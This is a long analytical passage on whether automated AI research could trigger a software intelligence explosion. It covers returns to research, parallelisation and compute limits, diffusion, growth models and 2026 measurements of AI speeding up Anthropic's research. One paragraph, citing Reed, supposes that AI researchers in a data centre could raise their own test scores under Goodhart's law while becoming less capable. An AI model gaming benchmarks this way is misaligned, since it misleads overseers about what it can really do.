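Davidson's hope that small experiments can replace large ones depends partly on how algorithms behave at different sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same standard. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to Transformers from the older LSTM design, raised it 7.9 times at this small size. The separate effects multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stays below 100 times even with published estimates for other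 innovations included.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million adjustable parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and more than 350 times at 2023 budgets. A 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between a model's size and its training data made little difference in small models, but reduced the computation needed by about 3.7 times at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

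The measured improvement therefore depends heavily on the size of the model. At a very small training budget, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for chips over ten years. If research effort doubled or tripled each year, a 20-fold improvement would imply an r of about 0.25 to 0.4, close to the economy-wide figure.

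This does not show that AI software has the economy's r, because a company in a software explosion would have today's large stock of chips and could use any algorithm that works best at that scale. But it would lose the gains from applying an old idea to ever more computation, as when the Transformer's advantage kept growing for years after its invention. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow progress in algorithms substantially. They add that some useful ideas may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests, so a company short of compute could miss them.

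Yet the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also give some support to Davidson. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage in models thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and their figure for 2017 is close to the 60 times in an earlier study. AI researchers might learn to spot promising ideas in the same way, by measuring how an advantage changes across several small model sizes. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. They also extended their curves to budgets more than a million times larger than the smallest runs they fitted, so small errors in slope become large errors in the result. When they varied the difference in slope by 25 per cent either way, the two size-dependent changes still accounted for most of the improvement, but the exact multiples are uncertain. They did not test changes in training data, and their study stops in 2023, before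 most of the progress in models that reason at length.

### How many researchers can work at once

Extra chips would not remove every limit. Two equally equipped teams can make twice as many cars as one, but if they do the same research, they make the same discovery twice. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this limits how much research effort anyone can use at one time.

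The Jones model allows for duplicated work through λ, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster, and a trillion times as many make it a million times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of automated AI research, treats duplication the same way and leaves aside shortages of compute for experiments and training. Ho and Whitfill think the absence of a limit is implausible. They write that even with infinitely many copies of a star AI researcher, a company could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because somebody has to run experiments and wait for them to finish.

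Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, so the factory could use more engineers. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and cites Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example from AI. In his model, effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work.

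Suppose r is 2 and λ is 1. After each doubling of software efficiency, a company then needs 41 per cent more research effort to keep improving it at the same pace. The doubling also lets the company run 100 per cent more AI researchers on the same chips.

- If its tools let it use all of them, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, as in the standard model.
- If it can use only 60 per cent more, each doubling takes 0.88 times as long. Progress still accelerates, but much more gradually.
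- If it can use only 41 per cent more, each doubling takes the same time as the last. Automation may have raised the speed of progress, but progress no longer accelerates.

In Trammell's analysis, an r below 1 still implies that the loop dies out, but an r above 1 no longer implies an explosion. The outcome also depends on how quickly the tools for parallel work improve, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied.

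Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to combine their work. But research effort in the United States has grown by only about 4 per cent a year since the 1930s, so managers had decades to develop the journals, specialities and laboratories that let more people work at once. An AI company could get a thousand times as many researchers within a few years. Economy-wide R&D offers no case of such an increase, so forecasters cannot use it to dismiss the difficulty of combining researchers' work or to estimate how much it would limit progress.

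AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education or an introduction to the project. Copies can share code, experiment records and results in a form they can all read directly, and they will presumably not leave to found competitors. Trammell expects that replacing people with AIs could therefore produce a large jump in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. But if the number of AI researchers kept growing fast, it would eventually again exceed what the tools could support.

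Copies of an AI also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, but expects developers will eventually be able to train teams of AIs that differ more from one another than people do.

Davidson considered a version of the same limit in the discussion of his essay. In his formula, research effort has a proportional effect at first and then adds less and less, so that a company could hardly ever reach ten times today's speed. He rejected it because, applied to other sciences, it would mean that adding researchers is useless beyond some point, and he knows of no field where that has happened. This is a good argument against a fixed limit but a weaker one against Trammell's, which can rise as tools improve and would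 take effect only when the number of researchers grows much faster than it has in any science.

### The length of a training run

A single training run is the simplest example of work that many researchers cannot share. A model learns in a long sequence of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before. A company with more chips can train more models at once, but the steps within one run must still happen in order. The largest runs take weeks or months, and a discovery that requires a newly trained model cannot help the AI researchers until the run ends.

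Forethought notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and infers that runs could become shorter and shorter during a software explosion. This is possible, but a company can use each gain in efficiency either to train an equally good model in less time or to train a better one in the same time.

Suppose a training run takes 90 days, and software efficiency then doubles ten times. If the company uses all the gains to save time, the run takes about two hours, but the new model is no better than the old one. If it uses them all to improve ability, the run still takes 90 days but uses about a thousand times the effective computation. If it splits the doublings equally, the run takes just under three days and uses 32 times the effective computation. An explosion that improves both speed and ability therefore improves each by less than the total efficiency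 gain.

Training time could matter most at the start, before efficiency gains have shortened the runs. With 90-day runs, a company that retrained its AI researchers after every batch of discoveries could finish at most four rounds in the first year, however many researchers it had. It could avoid part of the wait by updating an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It could also overlap several training runs, but with a fixed stock of chips, each run would get fewer chips and take longer.

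### Experiments that could measure the limits

Most of these numbers are guesses, and Ho and Whitfill think that analysing past data more cleverly would add little. They propose randomly assigning researchers compute budgets of different sizes and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm, which would separate the effect of compute from the effect of extra staff. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

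Varying only the compute budgets would measure the weight on compute. Measuring σ requires varying the number of researchers as well, which is much easier when the researchers are AI agents. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, cutting compute to a tenth would slow a team of today's size by a factor of about 4, and a team a hundred times larger by a factor of about 8. With a σ of 1, the cut would slow both teams by a factor of 3.2. An experimenter could therefore estimate σ by comparing how much the same cut in compute slows small and large teams.

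Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined task, such as improving the efficiency of NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. The results would show the group size at which agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Without a fixed period, an experimenter could mistake the growing difficulty of the problem for a limit on teamwork.

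NanoGPT trains small models, and Gundlach and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that the results would hold for large ones. Ho and Whitfill also want tests of how well algorithms discovered in small runs work in much larger ones. They also want to know how much past progress came from better training data, because they would doubt an explosion more if the share were large. Testing algorithms at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the question, because people would still have to interpret the results with models that may be wrong.

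## Whether AI improvements spread more easily than other inventions

Chips, experiments and training runs limit how fast an AI company can improve its own systems. Inventions outside AI also take time to spread into general use, a process called diffusion. A better corn seed doesn't raise harvests until farmers have heard of it, bought it and planted it, and a better machine tool does little until factories have installed it and retrained their staff. Meanwhile, rivals copy the idea and customers keep much of the saving. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give this as one reason they expect companies to use most AI systems outside research.

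An AI company largely avoids both problems when it uses a discovery in its own research. Suppose it finds a way to run its AI systems with 10 per cent less computing power. Within days, it can run 11 per cent more AI researchers on the same chips. It doesn't have to persuade any customers, and it keeps the whole benefit until somebody else has the same idea. Copying also does less harm to the pace of progress in AI than in other industries, because in Burtsev's model shared ideas strengthen the laboratories' combined feedback loop.

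Customers also receive improved AI systems quickly. A firm that already rents an AI model can switch to its successor without buying or building equipment. But the firm may need to reorganise its work to benefit much from the new model. A hospital that wants AI to draft letters to patients has to connect the AI to its records, choose who will check the letters and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A more capable model doesn't necessarily speed up these steps.

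AI research has adopted AI much faster than the wider economy has. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. Its worldwide sales have also grown very fast, but they still equal less than 1 per cent of annual capital investment in the United States alone.

The record of economy-wide R&D reflects the time inventions take to spread. Forecasts that use it to predict how fast AI research can improve itself will therefore tend to be too pessimistic. The record is much more relevant to predicting how AI research affects the rest of the economy, because those effects still depend on other people changing how they work.

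### Whether ordinary jobs come first

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it can take over research. If so, the economy would already have changed greatly by the time AI could do its own research, and a sudden acceleration inside a few companies would not come as a surprise.

To test the idea that research is mostly thinking, Erdil and Barnett looked at the work of medical scientists. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for the job. They judged that AI could do six of these by abstract reasoning alone, using only language, logic and mathematics. The six include writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. Only one of the five most important tasks was among them. The others called for laboratory skills, special equipment, coordination with colleagues or the ability to keep track of a long, complicated project. Weighting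 the tasks by O*NET's importance scores lowers the share that AI could do this way only slightly, from 43 to 40 per cent.

Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of twelve research occupations. They concluded that much of the work requires physical presence or a high degree of independence. On this view, the public would see several waves of job losses in routine work before AI sped up science much. They advised AI companies that assistants for everyday office work would be more profitable than models with the reasoning ability of a Nobel laureate.

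Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count teaching medical procedures as pure reasoning but don't count planning a study. A larger problem is that medical scientists have little in common with AI researchers. Three of the eight tasks that failed the test involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, and AI researchers handle none of these. They write code, run it on remote computers and read the results. The count for medical scientists therefore doesn't show that AI research will be late.

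Critics of the essay give four more reasons to expect AI research to be early:

- The best AI researchers earn very high salaries. If the first AI systems that can replace a skilled worker are scarce and expensive to run, companies will use them where the people they replace cost the most.
- Research tolerates failure. A researcher with nine bad ideas and one excellent one has done well, whereas a surgeon cannot work that way.
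- Governments regulate the work lightly. Doctors and lawyers need licences, but an AI company can hand over its own research without asking anybody.
- AI companies understand this job better than any other, and they own detailed records of it in their code and experiment logs.

The argument from salaries is stronger than it looks. The leading laboratories employ thousands of people, while the American economy employs more than 150 million, so a supply of AI workers too small to affect the economy could be enough to replace every AI researcher. Tolerance of failure is less of an advantage than it seems, because testing bad ideas takes computing power, which automated researchers would have in short supply. Regulation could also change, and Cunningham and colleagues think political limits could substantially slow the use of AI even after the technical conditions for acceleration are in place.

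Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that employers will hand jobs over to AI in the order it learns to do them. Cunningham and colleagues note that slow diffusion or regulation could leave people doing research that AI can do. The same is true of accounting or customer service. Erdil and Barnett may be right that an AI able to do all of AI research could also do most office jobs. But AI research could still be automated first, because an AI company could hand over its own research within weeks, while offices would take years.

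AI companies' priorities also support this view. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), the industry has narrowed its search for general intelligence to a focus on coding and AI research, roughly the opposite of what Erdil and Barnett recommended.

### A task list for AI research

Forecasters could settle part of this dispute by listing what AI researchers do and checking how much of it AI can already do. The government's database of occupations is too vague for this. Its closest entry is for computer and information research scientists, and the first of their 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

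Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&amp;D* (2026) proposes a replacement with more than sixty tasks in six categories, based on published research and brainstorming. One category covers running things. It includes watching training runs and repairing them when something goes wrong, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping the service to customers stable. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who drew up the list, rated each task by how much of it they think current AI does:

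| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally handy, for example for looking something up or polishing a report |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
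| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Denain and his colleagues admit that the ratings are personal judgements. Still, the list makes other evidence easier to interpret. When AI systems improve on a programming test, a forecaster can use the list to see which research tasks the test covers. Companies could also sort records of how their staff use AI into the same categories and publish comparable figures.

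The share of tasks that AI can do is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project consists of sixty equally long tasks that people must do one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. Automating three more tasks raises the project's speed from 2 times the original to 2.2 times if 30 were already automated, but from 10 times to 20 times if 54 were. Nearly all the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Erdil and Barnett cite labour-saving tools as evidence of bottlenecks, but those tools come from the stage when automation has the least effect, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if AI did everything.

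Some tasks may not need automating. AI systems doing research might never write memos for their colleagues, because they could share results in other ways. Denain and his colleagues also warn that future AI might make progress by methods that look nothing like today's research, in which case a list of tasks based on human work would miss what mattered.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

People who expect an intelligence explosion often assume that everything else follows from automating AI research. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of talk slides, begins with a well-known statement of this view by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He accepts that robotics may take longer and that society may be slow to allow AI in medicine and law, but he thinks automated AI engineers would soon remove the remaining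 obstacles.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why AI improvements may not spread easily to the rest of the economy. They distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, the skills that produce economic value in general. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only narrow capabilities, so it can keep accelerating whether or not AI gets much better at running a warehouse or advising a client.

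Broad capabilities, the skills that customers pay for, accelerate only if they keep responding to better algorithms. In the example from the Jones model with an r of 2, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 41 per cent faster. Suppose each doubling also cuts by a third how much broad capabilities gain from the next one, because the easy gains come first and AI then runs short of data about real work. Broad capabilities would then grow about 6 per cent more slowly after each doubling (1.41 × 0.67 = 0.94), even as algorithms improved faster.

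Cunningham and colleagues think such a split is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They add that the line between the two kinds of capability is blurred, because computers can check much of mathematics and programming as easily as they can check AI algorithms. A narrow acceleration would therefore affect some industries greatly and others hardly at all, and some of its gains might later spread to work that is harder to check.

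Algorithms may also improve unevenly. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient cuts total computing power by only about half, because the other process still uses as much as before. Other algorithms have a ceiling. Software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its full speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part that is limiting progress. They expect larger gains in running models efficiently, where testing takes few resources, than in designing new kinds of model, where it takes many.

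Reed goes further and argues that automated research inside a data centre cannot produce broad superintelligence on its own. He thinks AI gets good at what it practises, and AI companies have nothing for it to practise most jobs on. Programming is an exception because the internet holds an enormous record of programmers' work. For most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice, so training on it resembles learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. More efficient learning would not help much if the relevant data did not exist. Reed also does not think that AI researchers could simulate the missing experience, since much of it consists of how customers, voters or opponents react, which nobody can know in advance.

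An isolated AI would also struggle to tell whether it was improving. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, so a data centre full of AI researchers could raise its own test scores for a year and end up much less capable than one would expect from those scores.

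The strongest reply is that people learn new jobs from very little data, so an AI that learned as efficiently might need only a short time in each job. Reed doubts that a data centre could develop such an AI without a varied set of real problems to test it on. His argument that practice is expensive is weaker. He notes that an engineer currently takes about a week to build one training exercise to fix one observed failure, but automated researchers would make that labour cheap. AI companies are also not isolated, since they already have many paying customers and can learn from those who agree to share data.

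If Reed is even partly right, diffusion is one of the ways AI becomes more capable, and broad capabilities will arrive roughly as fast as firms and offices adopt AI. Ordinary technologies also improved as people used them, so their record would be a reasonable guide to broad capabilities. It would still be a poor guide to narrow capabilities, because AI researchers' own work already produces the data for those.

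### Weak links in the economy

Even very capable AI may add little to output while people remain the weak links in production. Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of 0.5.

In the simplest version, AI does some of the tasks without any limit on quantity, and everything else stays the same. If the country currently spends a share s of its income on those tasks, output rises to

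(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times its original level. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the cognitive work that people could do remotely, which they put at half of all labour income, or a third of output.

| Tasks that AI does without limit | Share of output | Gain if σ is 0.25 | Gain if σ is 0.5 | Gain if σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
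| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Remote cognitive work | 33% | 14% | 50% | 238% |

At a σ of 0.5, unlimited free software raises output by only 2 per cent. This fits the narrow scenario, since AI could transform programming with little visible effect on the national accounts. But the calculation assumes that software does only the jobs it already does, and it leaves out any research that better software would speed up. Unlimited cognitive work raises output by much more, 50 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is about 4 extra percentage points of growth a year, roughly twice the recent growth of American labour productivity.

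Jones and Tonetti then let automation advance gradually in both production and research, at a pace based on American history. Since 1950, the productivity of machines has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of people. They estimate that machines did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level, there would have been no TFP growth since then, or at least 45 per cent less on their most cautious assumptions. Automation has therefore been a main source of growth, by gradually moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

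If this process continues, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so gradually that output per person gains only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. Jones and Tonetti ran three versions, in which machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3 per cent of tasks, or come ever closer to doing all of them. The first ends in infinite income and the second in growth of only half a per cent a year, but all three give almost the same results for 75 years.

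A gain of 4 per cent over the twenty years to 2040 adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. That falls between two forecasts from 2024 that Jones and Tonetti cite. Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points.

Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimates of automation come from asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each period. They call this the key weak link in their results and warn that the numbers are likely to change.

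The choice of research equation matters more for the question of reference classes. Jones and Tonetti use one equation for all research, with values from Bloom and colleagues that give an r of about one third. Their model has a feedback loop, because machines take over research tasks as they improve, but it does not treat AI research separately or give it its own returns. The 4 and 19 per cent figures assume that AI research behaves like R&D in general and that automation continues at its historical pace, so they are not evidence for either assumption.

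### Loops that run through the wider economy

AI could also speed up its own progress by getting more and better chips. This can happen in three ways, all of which depend partly on diffusion.

AI could help to design chips that do more computing for the same money. Chip design is mostly computer work, like AI research, but factories still have to make the new chips. AI could also help to produce more chips, but building and running the factories, making their equipment and supplying their power take broad capabilities, probably including robotics. An AI company can also sell its services and spend the income on more chips, if customers find AI worth paying for.

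Cunningham and colleagues point out that the income loop can work for a whole economy or for one firm, and that it has clearly begun for single firms. A single firm can buy more chips without raising their price much. This is harder for the whole industry, which already buys most of the advanced chips for AI, so its spending partly pushes up the price until new factories open.

The loop through revenue and chips doesn't need better algorithms. Suppose that 10 per cent more capability brings in 10 per cent more revenue, which buys 10 per cent more chips, and that these chips raise capability by 5 per cent. Each gain then leads to another half as large, so the loop has a strength of 0.5 and its effect dies out. But if the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the two loops have a combined strength of 1.1 and progress accelerates, which neither could cause alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect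 the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and they focus their estimates on software.

### The network model

A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Davidson and colleagues combines these loops in one model. Each sector of research raises the productivity of others, and the economy's output pays for more research and more AI workers. If the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that output would reach infinity in a finite time.

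*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues, explains that whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth. The long-run growth rate rises steeply near that point, and automating 8 per cent of tasks would already double it. Anton Korinek, one of the four, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

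Thirteen per cent is surprisingly low, and a simplified calculation shows where it comes from. An economy can run more AI workers if AI software becomes more efficient, if a dollar buys more computing power or if more dollars are invested in chips. The calculation assumes that the number of AI workers rises by 1 per cent, that r is 1 for AI software, 5 for chips and 0.3 for all other research, and that the capital share is 40 per cent. The second column of the table shows how much each of these routes would eventually add to the number of AI workers if AI did all the work involved. The other two columns scale this down to the share of work that AI does.

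| Route | AI does all the work | AI does 13.3% of the work everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.00% | 0.13% | 1.00% |
| Chip research | 5.00% | 0.67% | 0.25% |
| Other research, through higher output | 0.50% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Ordinary production, through higher output | 1.00% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| Total | 7.50% | 1.00% | 1.33% |

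If the total is above 1 per cent, each increase in AI workers leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates. The calculation is much cruder than the NBER model, but it gives the same threshold of about 13 per cent. Chip research accounts for two thirds of the effect because past research has raised chip density reliably. Automating a task in chip research adds five times as much to growth as automating one in ordinary production.

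The last column matches the best-known result in the NBER paper. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. In the simplified calculation, fully automating software research alone would give a total of exactly 1, the threshold between steady and accelerating progress, and the small contributions from the other sectors take the total above it. Automating 5 per cent of the work in every sector, including software research, would give a total of only 0.38.

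The result therefore depends heavily on the returns to software research. With an r of 0.5, the total in the last column falls to 0.83, and with the economy-wide figure of 0.3 it falls to 0.63, so growth does not explode in either case. An r of about 0.7 or more is enough for explosive growth. The evidence on AI software is consistent with values that high, but also with lower ones. Whether AI software resembles the rest of R&D therefore matters almost as much here as it does for a loop confined to software.

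Davidson and colleagues also assume that AI workers and people can replace each other fairly easily across tasks (a σ of 1), which rules out bottlenecks from weak links. They think these bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough to make up for them. Jones and Tonetti assume a pace of automation close to the historical one, so the two papers differ mainly on how quickly AI will spread to new tasks. Neither paper has direct evidence on that.

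Davidson and colleagues add that even when the loops are strong enough, growth just above the threshold could take many decades to explode. The six-year result assumes fast initial growth and leaves out the time needed to build chip factories. If better chips took five years to reach data centres in large numbers, most of the chip route's contribution would come too late to affect a six-year simulation. Early progress would then rely on software research, which only just sustains itself at an r of 1, even before accounting for the computing power that experiments need.

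## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Erdil and Barnett doubt that there will be a software intelligence explosion, partly because earlier labour-saving tools did not make science dramatically faster. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ideas were also getting harder to find, and better tools may have helped keep the pace from falling. But if partial automation never visibly speeds up AI research, that would be a good reason to treat it like other R&D.

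That history ended before AI systems could work on a programming task for hours without help. Since then, AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI does. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has also examined the internal records of one company, Anthropic.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when the company's model, Claude, started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

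Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more productive researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, he concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. In a simple version of the calculation, if coding and everything else each count for half of a researcher's output, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research. If coding counts for a third, it gives 2 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and his assumption about quality is the obvious weak point, since AI-written code may be wordier.

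Staff surveys give larger numbers, and the numbers are rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported roughly 4 times with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. By the autumn, users of Anthropic's best internal model put it at about 12 times on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

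Self-reports are poor evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. An influential 2025 trial had found that AI tools made programmers slower.

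Results on tests of research skill are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Leading models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Many people have noticed that AI agents improve an algorithm quickly at first and then run out of easy gains. By August 2026, Claude was carrying out about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none at the start of the year.

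These figures show that AI does much of the work of AI research, but not that AI is improving faster, because the extra effort could be going into projects that matter little or ideas that are harder to find.

### The September calibration

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, estimated how close the feedback loop was to sustaining itself. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one scale. The strength of the loop is then a product of three numbers:

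loop strength = r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency)

Above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. They use their working value of 1 for r, the returns to research, and base the last number on past models, whose scores rose by about 6.5 points each time training computation grew 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as extra computation does.

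Nobody has measured the middle number, so they solve for the value it would need. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if one index point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points. At 15 per cent a point, that roughly doubles research effort, and at an r of 1, research effort must double for efficiency to double again at the same pace.

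Cunningham and colleagues then compare the threshold with experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no good evidence that AI made engineers faster. If staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and the loop's strength was about 0.56, a little over half of what is required.

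The answer depends heavily on r, which is where the choice of reference class comes in:

| r | Where the value comes from | Gain per point needed | Loop strength at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | US economy | over 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.83 | Chess engine | 19% | 0.47 |
| 1 | September calibration | 15% | 0.56 |
| 2.1 | Efficiency up tenfold a year, effort up threefold | 7% | 1.18 |

If AI research has the same returns as economy-wide R&D, we should expect the loop to stay far too weak. But with the highest published rate of progress in AI software, the same 9 per cent would already be enough.

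Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input to research, so a gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in research. If labour counts for half and computing power for the rest, a fourfold gain in labour becomes a twofold gain in research, and the loop's strength falls to 0.28. But the 9 per cent gain per point is an average over more than a year, during which the gain was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

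### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tests how the use of AI affects the speed of progress, which surveys cannot do. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

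The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

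METR was confident that training computation had not caused the change, because Anthropic's was not growing any faster than before. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since the scores began rising faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

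METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. People still run the research, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes both METR's confidence about training computation and its caution that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, although sceptics of an explosion expect shortages of computing power, data and ideas.

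Much of the evidence for these conclusions is missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

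### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Toby Ord, who has written about intelligence explosions, reads the published scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not rely mainly on the scores, which are just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. The reply is fair, but outsiders can examine only the evidence for 1.4, and have just a report that unpublished evidence supports 2.

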